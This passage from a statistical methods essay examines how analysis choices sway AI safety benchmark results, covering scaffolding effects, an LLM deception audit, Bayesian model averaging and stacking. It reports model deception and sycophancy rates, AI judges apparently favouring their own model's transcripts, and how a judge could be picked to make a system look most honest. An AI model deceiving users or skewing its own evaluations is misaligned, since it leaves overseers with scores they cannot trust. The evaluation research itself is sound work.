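|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Facts about AI (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
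| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The format can even change which model looks best. GPT-5.2 resists sycophancy most often in the multiple-choice version (57.1 percent), and Opus does in the open one (75.0 percent). But a program scored the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the open ones, so an elicitation choice and an analysis choice changed together. General leniency by the judge is an unlikely explanation, because it would have raised all five scores and two fell. However, the judge used a different rubric for each benchmark and may have been lenient on some.

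### Eighteen specifications, then 384

The primary specification curve tests whether the scaffold effects depend on three analysis choices: which benchmarks are included (all four, all but sycophancy, or all but XSTest and OR-Bench), which models are included (all six, all but Opus, or all but DeepSeek), and whether parse failures are counted as unsafe or dropped. Combining these options gives 18 specifications. For map-reduce, the median odds ratio is 0.62, and all 18 estimates are significant declines.

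Leaving out Opus or DeepSeek is a demanding check because map-reduce harms those two models most. Without Opus, the effect shrinks to −5.6 points but remains far from zero. Varying the benchmarks is a much less demanding check. No specification leaves out TruthfulQA or BBQ, which together account for the whole decline. The only benchmarks left out are the two on which map-reduce did no harm on average. A unanimous result was therefore close to certain once Gringras had settled on this list.

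The list also contains no elicitation choices. All 18 specifications reanalyse responses from a single implementation of map-reduce, in which the workers don't see the answer options. Restoring the options removed about 90 percent of the loss for Opus in the smaller experiment, but a reader couldn't tell this from the curve. The curve is good evidence that this implementation lowers this combination of scores, but it provides very little evidence about other ways to build a map-reduce scaffold.

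Gringras's exploratory curve covers five models and varies nine analysis choices across 384 specifications. Map-reduce appears in 256 of these, with a median odds ratio of 0.76, and 91 percent of those estimates are significant. The effect is in the same direction as on the primary curve, but it is weaker and no longer unanimous across specifications.

In the main analysis, the multi-agent scaffold slightly lowers the odds of a safe response, with an odds ratio of 0.95, and the primary curve tends in the same direction. But on the exploratory curve, 74.2 percent of the specifications show a significant improvement in safety. A developer could quote the exploratory result and a critic the main analysis, and both would be citing the paper accurately.

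Gringras remarks that a single specification would have hidden this inconsistency, but doesn't explain it. The most likely source is BBQ. The multi-agent scaffold raised accuracy from 96.8 to 98.6 percent on the ambiguous questions, where "unknown" is correct, but lowered it from 84.9 to 67.9 percent on the questions where the passage gives the answer. The choices that Gringras registered in advance included whether to score both kinds or only the ambiguous ones. By a rough calculation, scoring only the ambiguous ones would change the average multi-agent effect from −0.8 points to about +2 points. The primary curve always includes both kinds. If the exploratory curve varies this choice, or drops BBQ in some specifications, one would expect a reversal.

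A further experiment makes this explanation more plausible. Gringras put 600 of the questions through a chain of four calls and changed only the wording of the review instructions. Telling the model aggressively to look for bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. On questions where the passage contained the answer, the share of "unknown" responses rose from 9.4 to 31.6 percent. Telling the model to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA accuracy in all six. The multi-agent critic has similar instructions, so it probably catches some real errors but also leads the model to abandon some correct answers. Whether that makes the system safer depends on the estimand. The ambiguous questions alone are enough to measure whether the model avoids guessing from stereotypes, but measuring whether it also answers when the evidence is clear requires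 the other questions and a separate specification curve.

Both curves are smaller than planned. The registered protocol set a target of 1,000 to 2,000 specifications and 500 permutations (shuffled data sets for a joint test). Crossing all 29 choices in the protocol would yield about 5.4 billion combinations, so some selection was unavoidable. The paper lists the smaller curves among its deviations from the protocol. An earlier version reported a permutation p-value below 0.005 for map-reduce, but the October account of the primary curve includes only medians, ranges and counts of individually significant results, with no correction for testing many specifications.

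As in the hurricane study, such counts cannot replace a joint test, because the specifications share most of their responses. The counts also depend on how the standard errors are calculated. In the first version of the plot, the standard errors did not account for each question being reused across models and scaffolds. When Gringras corrected this, 13 of the 54 results on the plot (18 for each scaffold) became significant, although no estimate had changed. Eleven of the 13 were declines under ReAct or the multi-agent scaffold.

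The missing test matters little for map-reduce, since chance alone would almost never produce a pooled effect that large. It matters more for the multi-agent scaffold, where nobody can tell without it whether a 74.2 percent share of significant improvements is unusual or common.

### What changed between February and October

Gringras had publicized the first results in February, in the forum post *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* and in a policy brief, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026). Several of the figures look different in the October revision of the paper:

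| Result | February | October |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of map-reduce (points) | −7.3 | −7.3 |
| Effect of map-reduce on Opus | −11.2 | −15.5 |
| Effect of map-reduce on GPT-5.2 | −10.6 | −6.9 |
| Effect of map-reduce on Llama | −3.3 | +0.9 |
| BBQ, open-ended minus multiple-choice | +16.2 | +4.8 |
| Direct answers that resist sycophancy | 29.2% | 33.8% |
| Reliability of a combined safety score | 0.000 | 0.251 |

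The average effect of map-reduce did not change, but the effects on individual models moved by as much as 4 points, and one in the table changed sign. These shifts probably occurred partly because the benchmarks in the average had changed. The March version of the paper described sycophancy as a separate study of 12,000 responses, but the October average includes it. Because map-reduce makes Opus more sycophantic and Llama less so, adding those questions moves the effects on the two models in the directions shown in the table.

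The BBQ gap shrank only because the multiple-choice score rose from 83.0 to 94.3 percent, which means about 68 of 600 answers changed from unsafe to safe. The open-ended score stayed at 99.2 percent, and the scores on the other four tests in the format comparison didn't change. Gringras gives no reason for the increase. A change confined to one format of one benchmark suggests a fault in how the program handled those answers, but readers couldn't distinguish that from a rerun of those questions.

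That correction also weakened Gringras's March reply to the objection that a high score leaves little room to rise, so differences between benchmarks might reflect only their starting points. Gringras replied that BBQ and MMLU both started near 85 percent in multiple-choice form and then moved in opposite directions. BBQ's corrected starting score is 94.3 percent, so the two no longer start from the same place.

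The sycophancy figures changed because of the 2,000 mislabelled Gemini records. In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gemini resists the user's view in only 6.0 percent of direct answers, the lowest share of any model, but those answers came from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Removing them alone raises the average across models from 29.2 to about 33.9 percent. It also undid the post's finding that all three scaffolds slightly reduce sycophancy, by 2.1 to 2.5 points on average. In the October results, only the multi-agent scaffold has a significant effect, of 2.1 points, and the other two are within half a point of zero.

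The same records also affected the reliability coefficient, which is close to 1 if the benchmarks rank the models consistently and 0 if they don't. Gemini has the highest average on the other three benchmarks, so the records that put it last on sycophancy made the rankings look especially inconsistent. The post concludes from a coefficient of 0.000 that no combined safety score can be reliable. The October data still give 0 with those records included, but 0.251 with them excluded. The confidence interval for the second figure runs from 0 to 0.879, so the combined score could be useless or fairly good. Four benchmarks are too few to settle whether a combined score can be reliable, and the February wording was too strong.

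The October version changed some claims without giving new numbers for them. The post describes the format comparison as a separately preregistered confirmatory experiment, but the October version calls it exploratory, with a design fixed before data collection. In March, Gringras attributed 40 to 89 percent of the map-reduce loss to the change of format and the rest to real effects on alignment and to scoring. The October version says the data can't support such a split.

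The specification curve could have caught few of these problems. Every specification uses the same label for each record, and the primary curve never leaves Gemini out. The public record of the design and its deviations did help, because it lets outsiders follow what changed. It also helps them weigh Gringras's disclosure that Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models under test, did most of the work of building the test software. When Opus is excluded, the map-reduce result holds, but the small effects of ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold are no longer significant.

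### A deception audit that depends on the judge

The Microsoft team varied choices that the Harvard curves held fixed. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) presents software that takes a written list of measurement choices, generates test conversations, runs them and scores them. The main example, published in August, is an audit of deception in GPT-5.5. The team defines deception as a material misrepresentation, meaning that the system states or implies something that the facts and documents supplied for the test contradict or don't support. The definition leaves out intent because intent can't be determined from a transcript.

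In the baseline version, Grok-4.3 plays the user in 120 conversations of six turns. They cover six kinds of deceptive behaviour and four kinds of situation, with five scenarios for each combination. GPT-5.5 then judges its own transcripts against ten criteria. A conversation is compliant only if it meets every criterion that applies. By this measure, GPT-5.5 complied in 82 percent of the conversations.

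Fogliato and colleagues first measured how much the result varied when they kept the setup the same. Five new rounds of judging on the same transcripts gave 81 to 83 percent. Three sets of new conversations from the same scenarios gave 82 to 87 percent. They treat any result between 82 and 87 percent as ordinary variation between runs. Simonsohn and colleagues did not need this baseline, because a regression on fixed data gives the same answer every time.

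Most of the alternatives went beyond it:

- With GPT-5.5 instead of Grok-4.3 playing the user, compliance rose above 90 percent.
- On the original transcripts, it was 80 percent according to Opus-4.7 and 95 percent according to Grok-4.3.
- With GPT-5.5 as judge throughout, it was about 80 percent when any plausible evidence counted against the system, and above 90 percent when only unambiguous evidence did.

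A different simulated user produces new conversations, and Fogliato and colleagues point out that a higher rate could then mean either that the system behaved better or that the new user gave it fewer chances to deceive. Their chart also plots the four kinds of situation separately, with baseline rates from 77 to 87 percent. Those points describe different sets of conversations, so their spread isn't a disagreement about a single quantity.

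Judges with similar totals can still disagree about many individual conversations. The totals from GPT-5.5 and Opus-4.7 differed by only 2 points, but the two judges disagreed about 26 of the 120 conversations and both flagged only 10. Opus-4.7 was more likely to object when the system made mild concessions to a persistent user, while GPT-5.5 was more likely to object to literal errors of fact. When one overall judgement replaced the ten criteria, both totals were 84 percent, but the judges still disagreed about 20 conversations.

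Fogliato and colleagues went on to test two more systems with the same scenarios and had all three judges score every transcript. These are the compliance rates, in percent:

| Judge | GPT-5.5 tested | Opus-4.7 tested | Grok-4.3 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82 | 64 | 50 |
| Opus-4.7 | 80 | 97 | 67 |
| Grok-4.3 | 95 | 99 | 97 |

GPT-5.5 is 18 points ahead of Opus-4.7 when GPT-5.5 is the judge, and 17 points behind when Opus-4.7 is the judge. With 120 conversations per system, each gap is more than three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain the reversal. The small gaps in the last row could be due to chance, since 97 and 99 percent differ by only two or three conversations. Two of the three judges rank their own model first, which fits earlier findings that language models favour their own output. This doesn't prove favouritism here, because a model and a judge built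 from it may also apply the same standard for what counts as misleading.

A company could therefore support a claim that its system is the most honest of the three with a real audit by choosing the judge that favors it. Fogliato and colleagues recommend naming the judge and testing others. They also suggest that a difference between systems should likely not decide a release if reasonable changes in measurement can shift the results by as much.

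Their rule that one violation fails the whole conversation has a side effect that they work out themselves. If a judge wrongly flags each criterion with probability α, independently of the others, then a perfectly honest conversation with k applicable criteria fails with probability

1 − (1 − α)ᵏ.

If each of ten criteria has an independent 2 percent chance of being wrongly marked as failed, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. A flawless system would then score about 82 percent, which is GPT-5.5's baseline result. The real errors are surely not independent, and nobody has measured their rate, so this calculation does not estimate GPT-5.5's honesty. It does show that splitting one criterion into several can lower a compliance rate even when the system's behaviour stays the same.

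Deception may be unusually hard to define, so the team repeated a simpler version of the analysis for three other concepts. For crisis response, how the behaviour was elicited mattered most. The rate for the worst kind of prompt differed by more than 30 points from the rate for a natural mixture. The portrayal of disability showed the same pattern more weakly. In a test of whether a system infers sensitive attributes such as health or religion, changing the judge, scoring rule or type of prompt never moved the total by more than about 6 points. Some safety scores are evidently much easier to cherry-pick than others, and identifying them requires varying the measurement.

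### Hundreds of prompts and a consistent exaggeration

Neither study varied the wording of its questions on a large scale. The closest example comes from social science, where researchers use language models as simulated survey respondents. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Crainic, Yee and Koh describe Prompt Specification Curve Analysis. They list 2,592 defensible ways to prompt a model, which differ in such things as the framing of the question, the simulated person's description, the temperature and the number of examples. They ran 600 specifications across six models on three questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters.

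The expected gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans appeared in 95 percent of specifications for two of the questions and 83 percent for the third. On gun control, question framing accounted for about two and a half times as much of the variation as the choice of model did. On the other two questions, the choice of model mattered most, so a tester can't assume that the choice that matters most on one topic will also matter most on another.

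Crainic and colleagues could also compare the simulated answers with those of real people, which safety testers can rarely do. On the well-posed questions, the partisan gap among the simulated respondents was 1.71 to 2.17 times as wide as in the 2024 survey. Nearly all the prompts produced a gap in the same direction, but the models still exaggerated its size.

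## How Bayesian model averaging weights the specifications

A specification curve treats every estimate equally, even when some of the underlying statistical models fit the data far better than others. In *Which Text Matters*, Feldkircher, Prostmaier and colleagues (2026) object that such a curve shows how much conclusions vary but not which specifications the data support. They argue that Bayesian model averaging (BMA) does show this, because it weights each model by its probability given the data. "Model" here means a statistical model, such as a regression with a particular set of covariates, not an AI system.

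Researchers more often pick the best-fitting model and report its estimate as if they had considered no others. Steel (2019), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, warns that this makes results look more precise than they are. One example is research on whether the death penalty deters murder, where different assumptions changed the estimate from 20.9 net lives saved per execution to 63.6 lost.

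### From Bayes' rule to a weighted average

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis after seeing some data is proportional to its probability beforehand times the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. BMA applies the rule to whole models.

Suppose a system gives safe answers to 9 of 10 harmful requests. Model A assumes its long-run safe rate is exactly 90 percent, while model B assumes every rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally plausible. Before looking at the data, the analyst assigns each model a prior model probability, P(M), which in this example is 0.5 for both.

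The analyst then needs the marginal likelihood, which is the probability that a model gives to the observed data, averaged over its unknown parameters:

P(y | M) = ∫ P(y | θ, M) P(θ | M) dθ

Here y is the data, θ stands for the parameters, and P(θ | M) is their prior distribution within the model. Model A has no unknown parameter, so its marginal likelihood is the binomial probability of 9 safe answers in 10, which is 10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1 = 0.387. For model B, averaging over all possible rates makes every count from 0 to 10 equally probable, so the marginal likelihood is 1/11, or 0.091. Model B can fit the data as well as model A, because 90 percent is one of the rates it allows, but it scores lower because it also assigns probability to ten results that did not happen. The marginal likelihood therefore penalizes flexibility without any extra rule. Dividing model A's marginal likelihood by model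 B's gives a Bayes factor of about 4.3 in favour of model A.

Bayes' rule turns these numbers into posterior model probabilities:

P(Mₖ | y) = P(y | Mₖ) P(Mₖ) / Σⱼ P(y | Mⱼ) P(Mⱼ)

Model A gets 0.387/(0.387 + 0.091) = 0.81 and model B gets 0.19. These probabilities are the weights in the averaged estimate of any quantity Δ that has the same meaning in every model:

E(Δ | y) = Σₖ E(Δ | Mₖ, y) P(Mₖ | y)

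In this example, Δ is the safe rate. It is 90 percent under model A and, after updating on the data, 83.3 percent under model B, so the weighted average is 0.81 × 90 + 0.19 × 83.3, or 88.7 percent. If only 7 of the 10 answers had been safe, model A's weight would have been 0.39 and the average about 76 percent.

The averaged estimate also has a wider margin of error when the models disagree. Its variance is

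Var(Δ | y) = Σₖ wₖ [Varₖ + (Eₖ − Ē)²],

where wₖ is a model's weight, Eₖ and Varₖ are its own estimate and variance, and Ē is the average. The second term inside the brackets is the uncertainty that an analyst ignores by reporting only one model.

BMA is most often used to decide which covariates belong in a regression. *Bayesian model averaging* (Fragoso and Louzada Neto, 2015), a review of 587 articles on the method, notes that p candidates make 2ᵖ possible models, since each candidate can be in or out. Ten candidates make 1,024 models. The probability that a given variable belongs in the regression is the sum of the posterior probabilities of all the models that contain it.

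### A shortcut for the weights

The integral in the marginal likelihood rarely has a simple solution. A common approximation uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = −2 log(L) + d log(n)

L is the likelihood at the best-fitting parameter values, d is the number of parameters, n is the number of observations, and the logarithms are natural. Lower values are better. Foygel and Drton (2011), in *Bayesian model choice and information criteria in sparse generalized linear models*, explain where the penalty comes from. With plenty of data, only parameter values close to the best-fitting ones make the data at all probable. In that small region the prior is nearly flat and the likelihood is shaped like a bell curve, so the integral is roughly the curve's height times its width. For each parameter, the width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and taking −2 times the logarithm turns each factor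 of 1/√n into a penalty of log(n).

With equal prior probabilities, the weights are approximately

wₖ = exp(−BICₖ/2) / Σⱼ exp(−BICⱼ/2).

Suppose a developer compares two scaffolds using logs of real use, in which scaffold B received longer requests. Length could not have differed if both scaffolds had answered the same requests. A regression that adjusts for request length estimates the effect of scaffold B on the safe rate at −2 points, and a regression without that covariate estimates it at −6. The BIC is 1,000 with the covariate and 1,010 without it. This difference of 10 gives the weaker model a relative weight of exp(−5) = 0.0067 and a share of 0.0067/1.0067, or about 0.7 percent. The odds in favor of the model with the covariate are 148 to 1, just below the 150 to 1 at which Raftery (1996) starts to call evidence "very strong". The averaged effect is −2.03 points, while equal weights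 would have given −4.

If the BIC values had differed by only 2, the weaker model would have received 27 percent of the weight and the average would have been −3.1. With a standard error of 1 point in each regression, the averaged estimate would have a standard error of about 2 points, because the two regressions give different estimates and the data don't clearly favour either one.

### Guarding against lucky covariates

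Chen and Chen (2008) pointed out in *Extended Bayesian information criteria for model selection with large model spaces* that the ordinary BIC becomes too lenient when there are many candidate covariates. Giving every model equal prior probability favors the sizes that the most models share. Of the 1,024 models that ten covariates allow, 252 contain exactly five and only one contains none. Having more candidates also makes it more likely that a useless one will look helpful by luck.

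The extended BIC adds a further penalty. For a model that uses k of the p candidates, it is

EBIC = BIC + 2γ log C(p, k),

where C(p, k) is the number of ways to choose k covariates from p. Setting γ to 0 gives back the ordinary BIC. Setting it to 1 corresponds to a prior that splits probability equally among the possible sizes, and then equally among the models of each size.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 observations and 50 candidate covariates, none of which has any effect. A model with one covariate has a better ordinary BIC than the empty model only if the covariate raises 2 log(L) by more than log(1,000), or 6.9. A covariate with no effect does this about 0.9 percent of the time. If the 50 are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 35 percent. The extended BIC with γ = 1 adds 2 log(50) to the threshold, raising it to 14.7. A covariate with no effect exceeds this threshold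 about 0.012 percent of the time, and the chance that at least one of the 50 does is about 0.6 percent. The extended BIC is therefore stricter here than the usual Bonferroni correction, which divides a 5 percent significance level by 50 and allows 0.1 percent for each covariate.

A stricter threshold also excludes more covariates that do matter. In the simulations in *Extended Bayesian Information Criteria for Gaussian Graphical Models* (2010), the extended criterion produced many fewer false discoveries than the ordinary one. It found about as many true links when those links were strong, but missed noticeably more when there were many weak links.

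### The case against the median

Semken and Rossell propose replacing the median of a specification curve with Bayesian specification curve analysis (BSCA), which uses these weights. They object that the median weights all specifications equally and combines effects on different outcomes, which may have opposite signs.

The objection to equal weights builds on *The Difference Between Instability and Uncertainty* (Slez, 2019), a comment on an earlier method that also weighted all models equally. Slez called an unweighted average "a degenerate form of Bayesian model averaging" because the analyst starts with equal prior probabilities and never updates them, so a model keeps its full weight however strong the evidence against it.

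Semken and Rossell demonstrate the consequence by simulation. Each simulated data set has 1,000 observations of an outcome, a treatment x and one covariate z, which is correlated with x and affects the outcome. The true coefficient of x, with z held fixed, is zero. There are two specifications. The regression with z correctly estimates the coefficient at about 0, and the regression without z attributes the effect of z to x and estimates it at about 1. The median of the two is about 0.5, and more data would only make the analyst more certain of that wrong answer. Over 100 runs, the results were as follows:

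| Method | Average bias | Runs that wrongly rejected "no effect" |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the specification curve | 0.498 | 100% |
| BMA | −0.001 | 0% |

The BMA test rejects "no effect" when the posterior probability that x belongs in the regression is above 95 percent. When Semken and Rossell set the true coefficient to 1, the test detected the effect in every run. In a harder version with six treatments, two of which had no effect, it detected the four real effects in every run. They report no false positives for this version in the text, but their table shows one in 100 runs for one of the two ineffective treatments.

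The contrast is stark partly because the choice between the models is easy in this simulation. Leaving out z doubles the variance that the regression can't explain, so the BIC values differ by about 1,000 × log(2) − log(1,000), or 686. That gives the wrong model a weight of about 10⁻¹⁴⁹. Simonsohn and colleagues require specifications to be statistically valid, so an analyst who knew that z mattered would not have put the regression without it on the curve. The result applies to cases where nobody knows in advance that z matters. It also assumes that the effect of interest is the one with z held fixed, and whether that is true depends on whether z causes x or x causes z.

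Young (2019), in *The Difference Between Causal Analysis and Predictive Models*, a reply to Slez, argues that weighting models by fit is reasonable for predicting an outcome but "deeply flawed" for estimating a treatment's effect. One of his reasons is that a covariate can bias the effect without improving the fit much. Changing the coefficient of z in the simulation from 1 to 0.05 shows this. Including z then typically improves the fit by about 3.5 on the BIC scale, but the penalty for the extra parameter is 6.9. As long as x stays in both regressions, the one without z gets about 85 percent of the weight. It overstates the effect of x by 0.05, more than its standard error of about 0.03. BMA protects well against omitting strong predictors of the outcome, but much less well against omitting weak predictors that are closely tied to the treatment.

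### Parents, teenagers and opposite answers

The objection about opposite effects comes from real data. Semken and Rossell reanalysed two of the surveys from which Orben and Przybylski had concluded that technology use was scarcely more closely tied to low well-being among teenagers than regularly eating potatoes was. One covers 75,083 American students and the other 11,884 British teenagers. They estimated the association separately for each technology and each measure of well-being:

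| Heavy use, compared with none | Outcome | Reported by | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic devices, 5 or more hours a day (US) | Thoughts of suicide | Teenagers | 1.88 (1.76–2.00) |
| Social media, 7 or more hours a day (UK) | Depressive symptoms | Teenagers | 2.72 (1.92–3.85) |
| Social media, 7 or more hours a day (UK) | Low self-esteem | Teenagers | 1.52 (1.00–2.75) |
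| Social media, 7 or more hours a day (UK) | High total difficulties | Parents | 0.49 (0.38–0.62) |

Teenagers who used social media heavily were worse off by their own reports but had fewer difficulties by their parents' reports. Averaging the first and last British results on the logarithmic scale would give an odds ratio of about 1.15, and both associations would nearly disappear. Pooling technologies had a similar effect in the American data, where heavy television use was not associated with more thoughts of suicide and moderate use was associated with fewer.

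The disagreement between parents and teenagers may come partly from the questions they were asked. The teenagers answered questionnaires about mood and self-esteem, while the parents rated a broader set of problems, including behaviour and hyperactivity. Semken and Rossell leave the explanation open. The deception audit of GPT-5.5 had a similar problem, because its judges sometimes objected to different things.

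The new findings are only partly due to BMA. Separating the technologies and outcomes revealed the opposite signs, and an ordinary specification curve for each pair could have done that too. Semken and Rossell also used validated cutoffs for the questionnaires, corrected minor coding errors and added covariates to the American analysis, including sex and school grade. They compared the heaviest users with people who reported no use, which makes an association look larger than comparing adjacent levels of use would. If 15 percent of non-users had thoughts of suicide, an odds ratio of 1.88 would mean that about 25 percent of the heaviest users did.

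The results also don't show that technology causes the harm, since unhappy teenagers may turn to their devices more. Semken and Rossell mention that Orben and Przybylski, who gave them code and feedback, had since moved on to studying individual technologies themselves.

In a further analysis of the British data, the association between heavy social media use and depressive symptoms was 1.1 points larger in girls than in boys, on a scale from 1 to 10. The difference was not significant when Semken and Rossell reduced each questionnaire to a yes-or-no outcome, and they attributed this to the loss of information.

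### The BSCA chart and the models behind it

A BSCA chart adds each model's posterior probability and the averaged estimate to a specification curve. The probabilities appear in a panel between the estimates and the rows of choices, and estimates from more probable models have larger markers. The averaged estimate appears to the left, with its interval and full distribution. When there are too many models to draw, the chart omits the least probable ones. The American chart shows the 100 most probable of 1,024 models, and all the leading ones include sex and school grade.

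Each chart covers one outcome. A second type shows the averaged estimates for all the outcomes side by side. For the British survey, it covers five technologies and eight measures of well-being. Semken and Rossell allow an overall average across outcomes but advise against relying on it. If nine of ten questionnaire items measure nearly the same thing, the overall average mostly reflects those nine.

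In the earlier invented comparison of scaffolds A and B, the three treatments of parse failures would count as three outcomes, each with its own average. An analyst can't use the weights to choose between those treatments, because each one changes the data the models are fitted to. The manual for the statistics package Stata warns that Bayes factors are meaningless unless every model is fitted to the same data set, so an analyst can't use them to rank prompts either.

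Averaging the treatment coefficient over models makes sense only if it means the same thing in all of them. Suppose scaffold B lowers the safe rate by 8 points on hacking requests, which make up 30 percent of the test, and by 1 point on the rest. The average effect is 0.3 × (−8) + 0.7 × (−1) = −3.1 points. A model with one effect for all requests will estimate something close to that. A model with separate effects for the two groups, in which hacking requests are coded 1 and others 0, has a treatment coefficient of −1, because the coefficient describes only the requests coded 0. Averaging the two coefficients would mix the effect across all requests with the effect on non-hacking requests.

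Semken and Rossell avoid this by coding each subgroup so that its values sum to zero over the whole sample. Hacking requests get 0.7 (one minus their share) and all others get −0.3. (The formula printed in their paper has these two values the wrong way round, and the sum would then be zero only for groups of equal size.) They code the treatment as ½ for one scaffold and −½ for the other, so its coefficient is still the difference between the two. The effect on any request is now

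β + δg,

where g is the subgroup code, β = −3.1 and δ = −7. For hacking requests this gives −3.1 − 7 × 0.7 = −8, and for the others −3.1 + 7 × 0.3 = −1. The coefficient β is the average effect whether or not the model allows for subgroups. The coding can't make odds ratios fully comparable, however. In logistic regression, adding a covariate that predicts the outcome can change the treatment's odds ratio even when the covariate is unrelated to the treatment.

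When theory requires a covariate in the regression, the analyst can set its prior probability of inclusion to 1, which removes every model without it, and use the data to weight the models that remain. In the logs example, forcing request length into every model would leave only the estimate of −2 points, whatever the BIC of the other regression. Semken and Rossell want analysts to justify and report such choices and, if possible, register them in advance. The covariate must also have been recorded, because no weighting scheme can adjust for one that is missing from the data.

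### Weights depend on the priors and the list

Changing the prior on a parameter can greatly change the models' weights while leaving the estimates almost the same. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a parameter whose estimate is likely to lie between −1 and 1. Normal priors centred on zero with standard deviations of 10 and 100 are both practically flat over that range. But the wider prior spreads its probability over far more values that the data rule out, so switching to it divides the model's marginal likelihood by about 10. If the model and its only rival had started with equal weights, its weight would fall from 50 percent to about 9 percent. Steel adds that this sensitivity does not disappear as the sample grows.

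The priors on the coefficients can distort BMA's weights even when the true model is on the list. Yao and colleagues simulated data from a regression with 15 covariates and compared 15 nested models, the largest of which was the true one. With a large sample, almost every method they tried put all its weight on the full model. BMA did not, which they attribute to those priors.

The BIC avoids an explicit choice of parameter prior, which Wagenmakers (2007) counts among its advantages, but it corresponds to a particular prior that carries about as much information as a single observation. Using it by default at least prevents an analyst from trying several priors and keeping the one that gives the most convenient weights. Anyone who chooses a prior can vary it and report how the results change, as Kass and Raftery (1995) recommend. Fragoso and Louzada Neto found that some researchers neither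 stated their prior model probabilities nor cited a source for them.

The weights also depend on which models the analyst lists. Posterior probabilities add up to 1, so a model can get 99 percent of the weight by being much better than the other listed models, even if all of them are poor. If the analyst gives every listed model the same prior probability but lists one of them twice, that model gets twice the prior weight of each of the others. Near-copies have almost the same effect, so adding several measures of much the same thing can tilt the average as well as the median. The analyst can use special priors to compensate for the overlap, but has to notice it first.

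Most regressions used in BMA also assume that each covariate has a straight-line effect. Feldkircher and colleagues warn that such a model may discard a covariate whose effect rises and then falls, even if that effect is strong. They therefore also estimate the shape of each effect from the data. When they related 45 measures of the European Central Bank's language to inflation forecasts, they found that no curved effects were needed.

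### When every model is wrong

BMA is designed for the case in which one of the listed models is true and the analyst doesn't know which. With enough data, the true model's weight approaches 1. If none of the models is true, the weight of the model closest to the truth, by a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, still approaches 1.

Yao and colleagues illustrate this with data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1. The eight candidate models have the same standard deviation and whole-number means from 1 to 8, so all are wrong. The log of the ratio of the weight on the model with mean 3 to the weight on the model with mean 4 is n × (3.5 − ȳ), where n is the number of observations and ȳ is the sample mean. If ȳ is exactly 3.4, the odds in favour of 3 are about 2.7 to 1 after 10 observations, 148 to 1 after 50 and 22,000 to 1 after 100. The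 averaged estimate settles on 3, with hardly any allowance for uncertainty about the model.

Because the sample mean varies by chance, the weights are erratic as well as overconfident. With 50 observations, the model with mean 3 gets more than 99.3 percent of the weight in about half of all samples, and the model with mean 4 gets that much in about 8 percent. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2024) describes this pattern, in which a moderate change in the sample can shift nearly all the probability to another model. One cause it identifies is that the models underestimate how variable the data are. AI evaluations are prone to this. If an analyst treats 800 responses to 200 requests as 800 independent observations, differences in fit will look more reliable than they are, and the weights will be too extreme.

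Large samples therefore tend to turn model averaging into model selection. Semken and Rossell report that one model received a high posterior probability in each of their analyses of the teenager data. They regard this as a strength, because the averaged estimate then approaches the one from the best model. Young thinks such weights should not be used for causal questions, because they remove the alternatives before a reader can see them. A BSCA chart partly answers that objection because it still shows the next most probable models, but its averaged interval will be nearly as narrow as one from a single regression.

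Yao and colleagues recommend stacking for cases in which no listed model is true. The analyst removes one observation, fits every model to the rest, and records the probability that each model gives to the missing observation. After repeating this for all n observations, the analyst chooses the weights that make the combined prediction as good as possible:

maximize Σᵢ log[ Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ) ], with every wₖ ≥ 0 and Σₖ wₖ = 1

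Here y₋ᵢ means all the data except observation i. BMA weights each model by the probability that it alone is correct, whereas stacking chooses the mixture that predicts best, so several models can keep substantial weights however large the sample becomes. In the example with mean 3.4, the best mixture puts roughly 60 percent on the model with mean 3 and 40 percent on the model with mean 4. Across 500 simulated data sets, stacking predicted new observations better than BMA except when the sample was extremely small. Adding more copies of the model with mean 4 made BMA's predictions worse but did not change stacking's.

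Stacking weights are unstable in small samples, and Yao and colleagues found that their fast approximation to the leave-one-out step worked poorly with fewer than about five observations per parameter. In an evaluation with several responses to each request, the analyst should leave out whole requests rather than single responses, because the remaining responses to the same request would make the missing one too easy to predict. A stacking weight of 60 percent doesn't mean that a model has a 60 percent chance of being true. The weights suit a claim about how often a system will respond safely to similar requests in future, but using them to average the scaffold coefficients from several regressions may not recover the scaffold's effect.

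A 2018 survey of model averaging in ecology by Dormann and colleagues points out that estimating the weights adds uncertainty, so estimated weights may do no better than equal ones. Yao and colleagues would ideally avoid separate weights by fitting one larger model that contains all the candidates as special cases, but building such a model can take a lot of thought and computation.

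## When adjusting for a covariate biases the result

BMA favours covariates that help to explain the outcome, and stacking favours those that help to predict it, but neither method accounts for causation. Adjusting for a covariate that predicts safety very well can still bias the estimate of a scaffold's effect, because the scaffold affects some covariates.

### Confounders, mediators and colliders

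Suppose a developer has 1,000 logged responses from scaffold A and 1,000 from scaffold B. The log gives a verdict on each response and has a column headed "length":

| | Scaffold A | Scaffold B |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 760 of 800 safe (95%) | 190 of 200 safe (95%) |
| Long | 150 of 200 safe (75%) | 600 of 800 safe (75%) |
| All | 910 of 1,000 safe (91%) | 790 of 1,000 safe (79%) |

Scaffold B is 12 points less safe overall, but the scaffolds are equally safe on short entries and equally safe on long ones. The effect of switching from A to B is therefore either −12 points or 0, depending on what the column records.

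If the covariate records the length of the user's request, then B received more long requests, which are harder to answer safely. Length is a confounder because it affects both which scaffold handles a request and how safe the answer is. Adjusting for it gives the correct estimate, 0.

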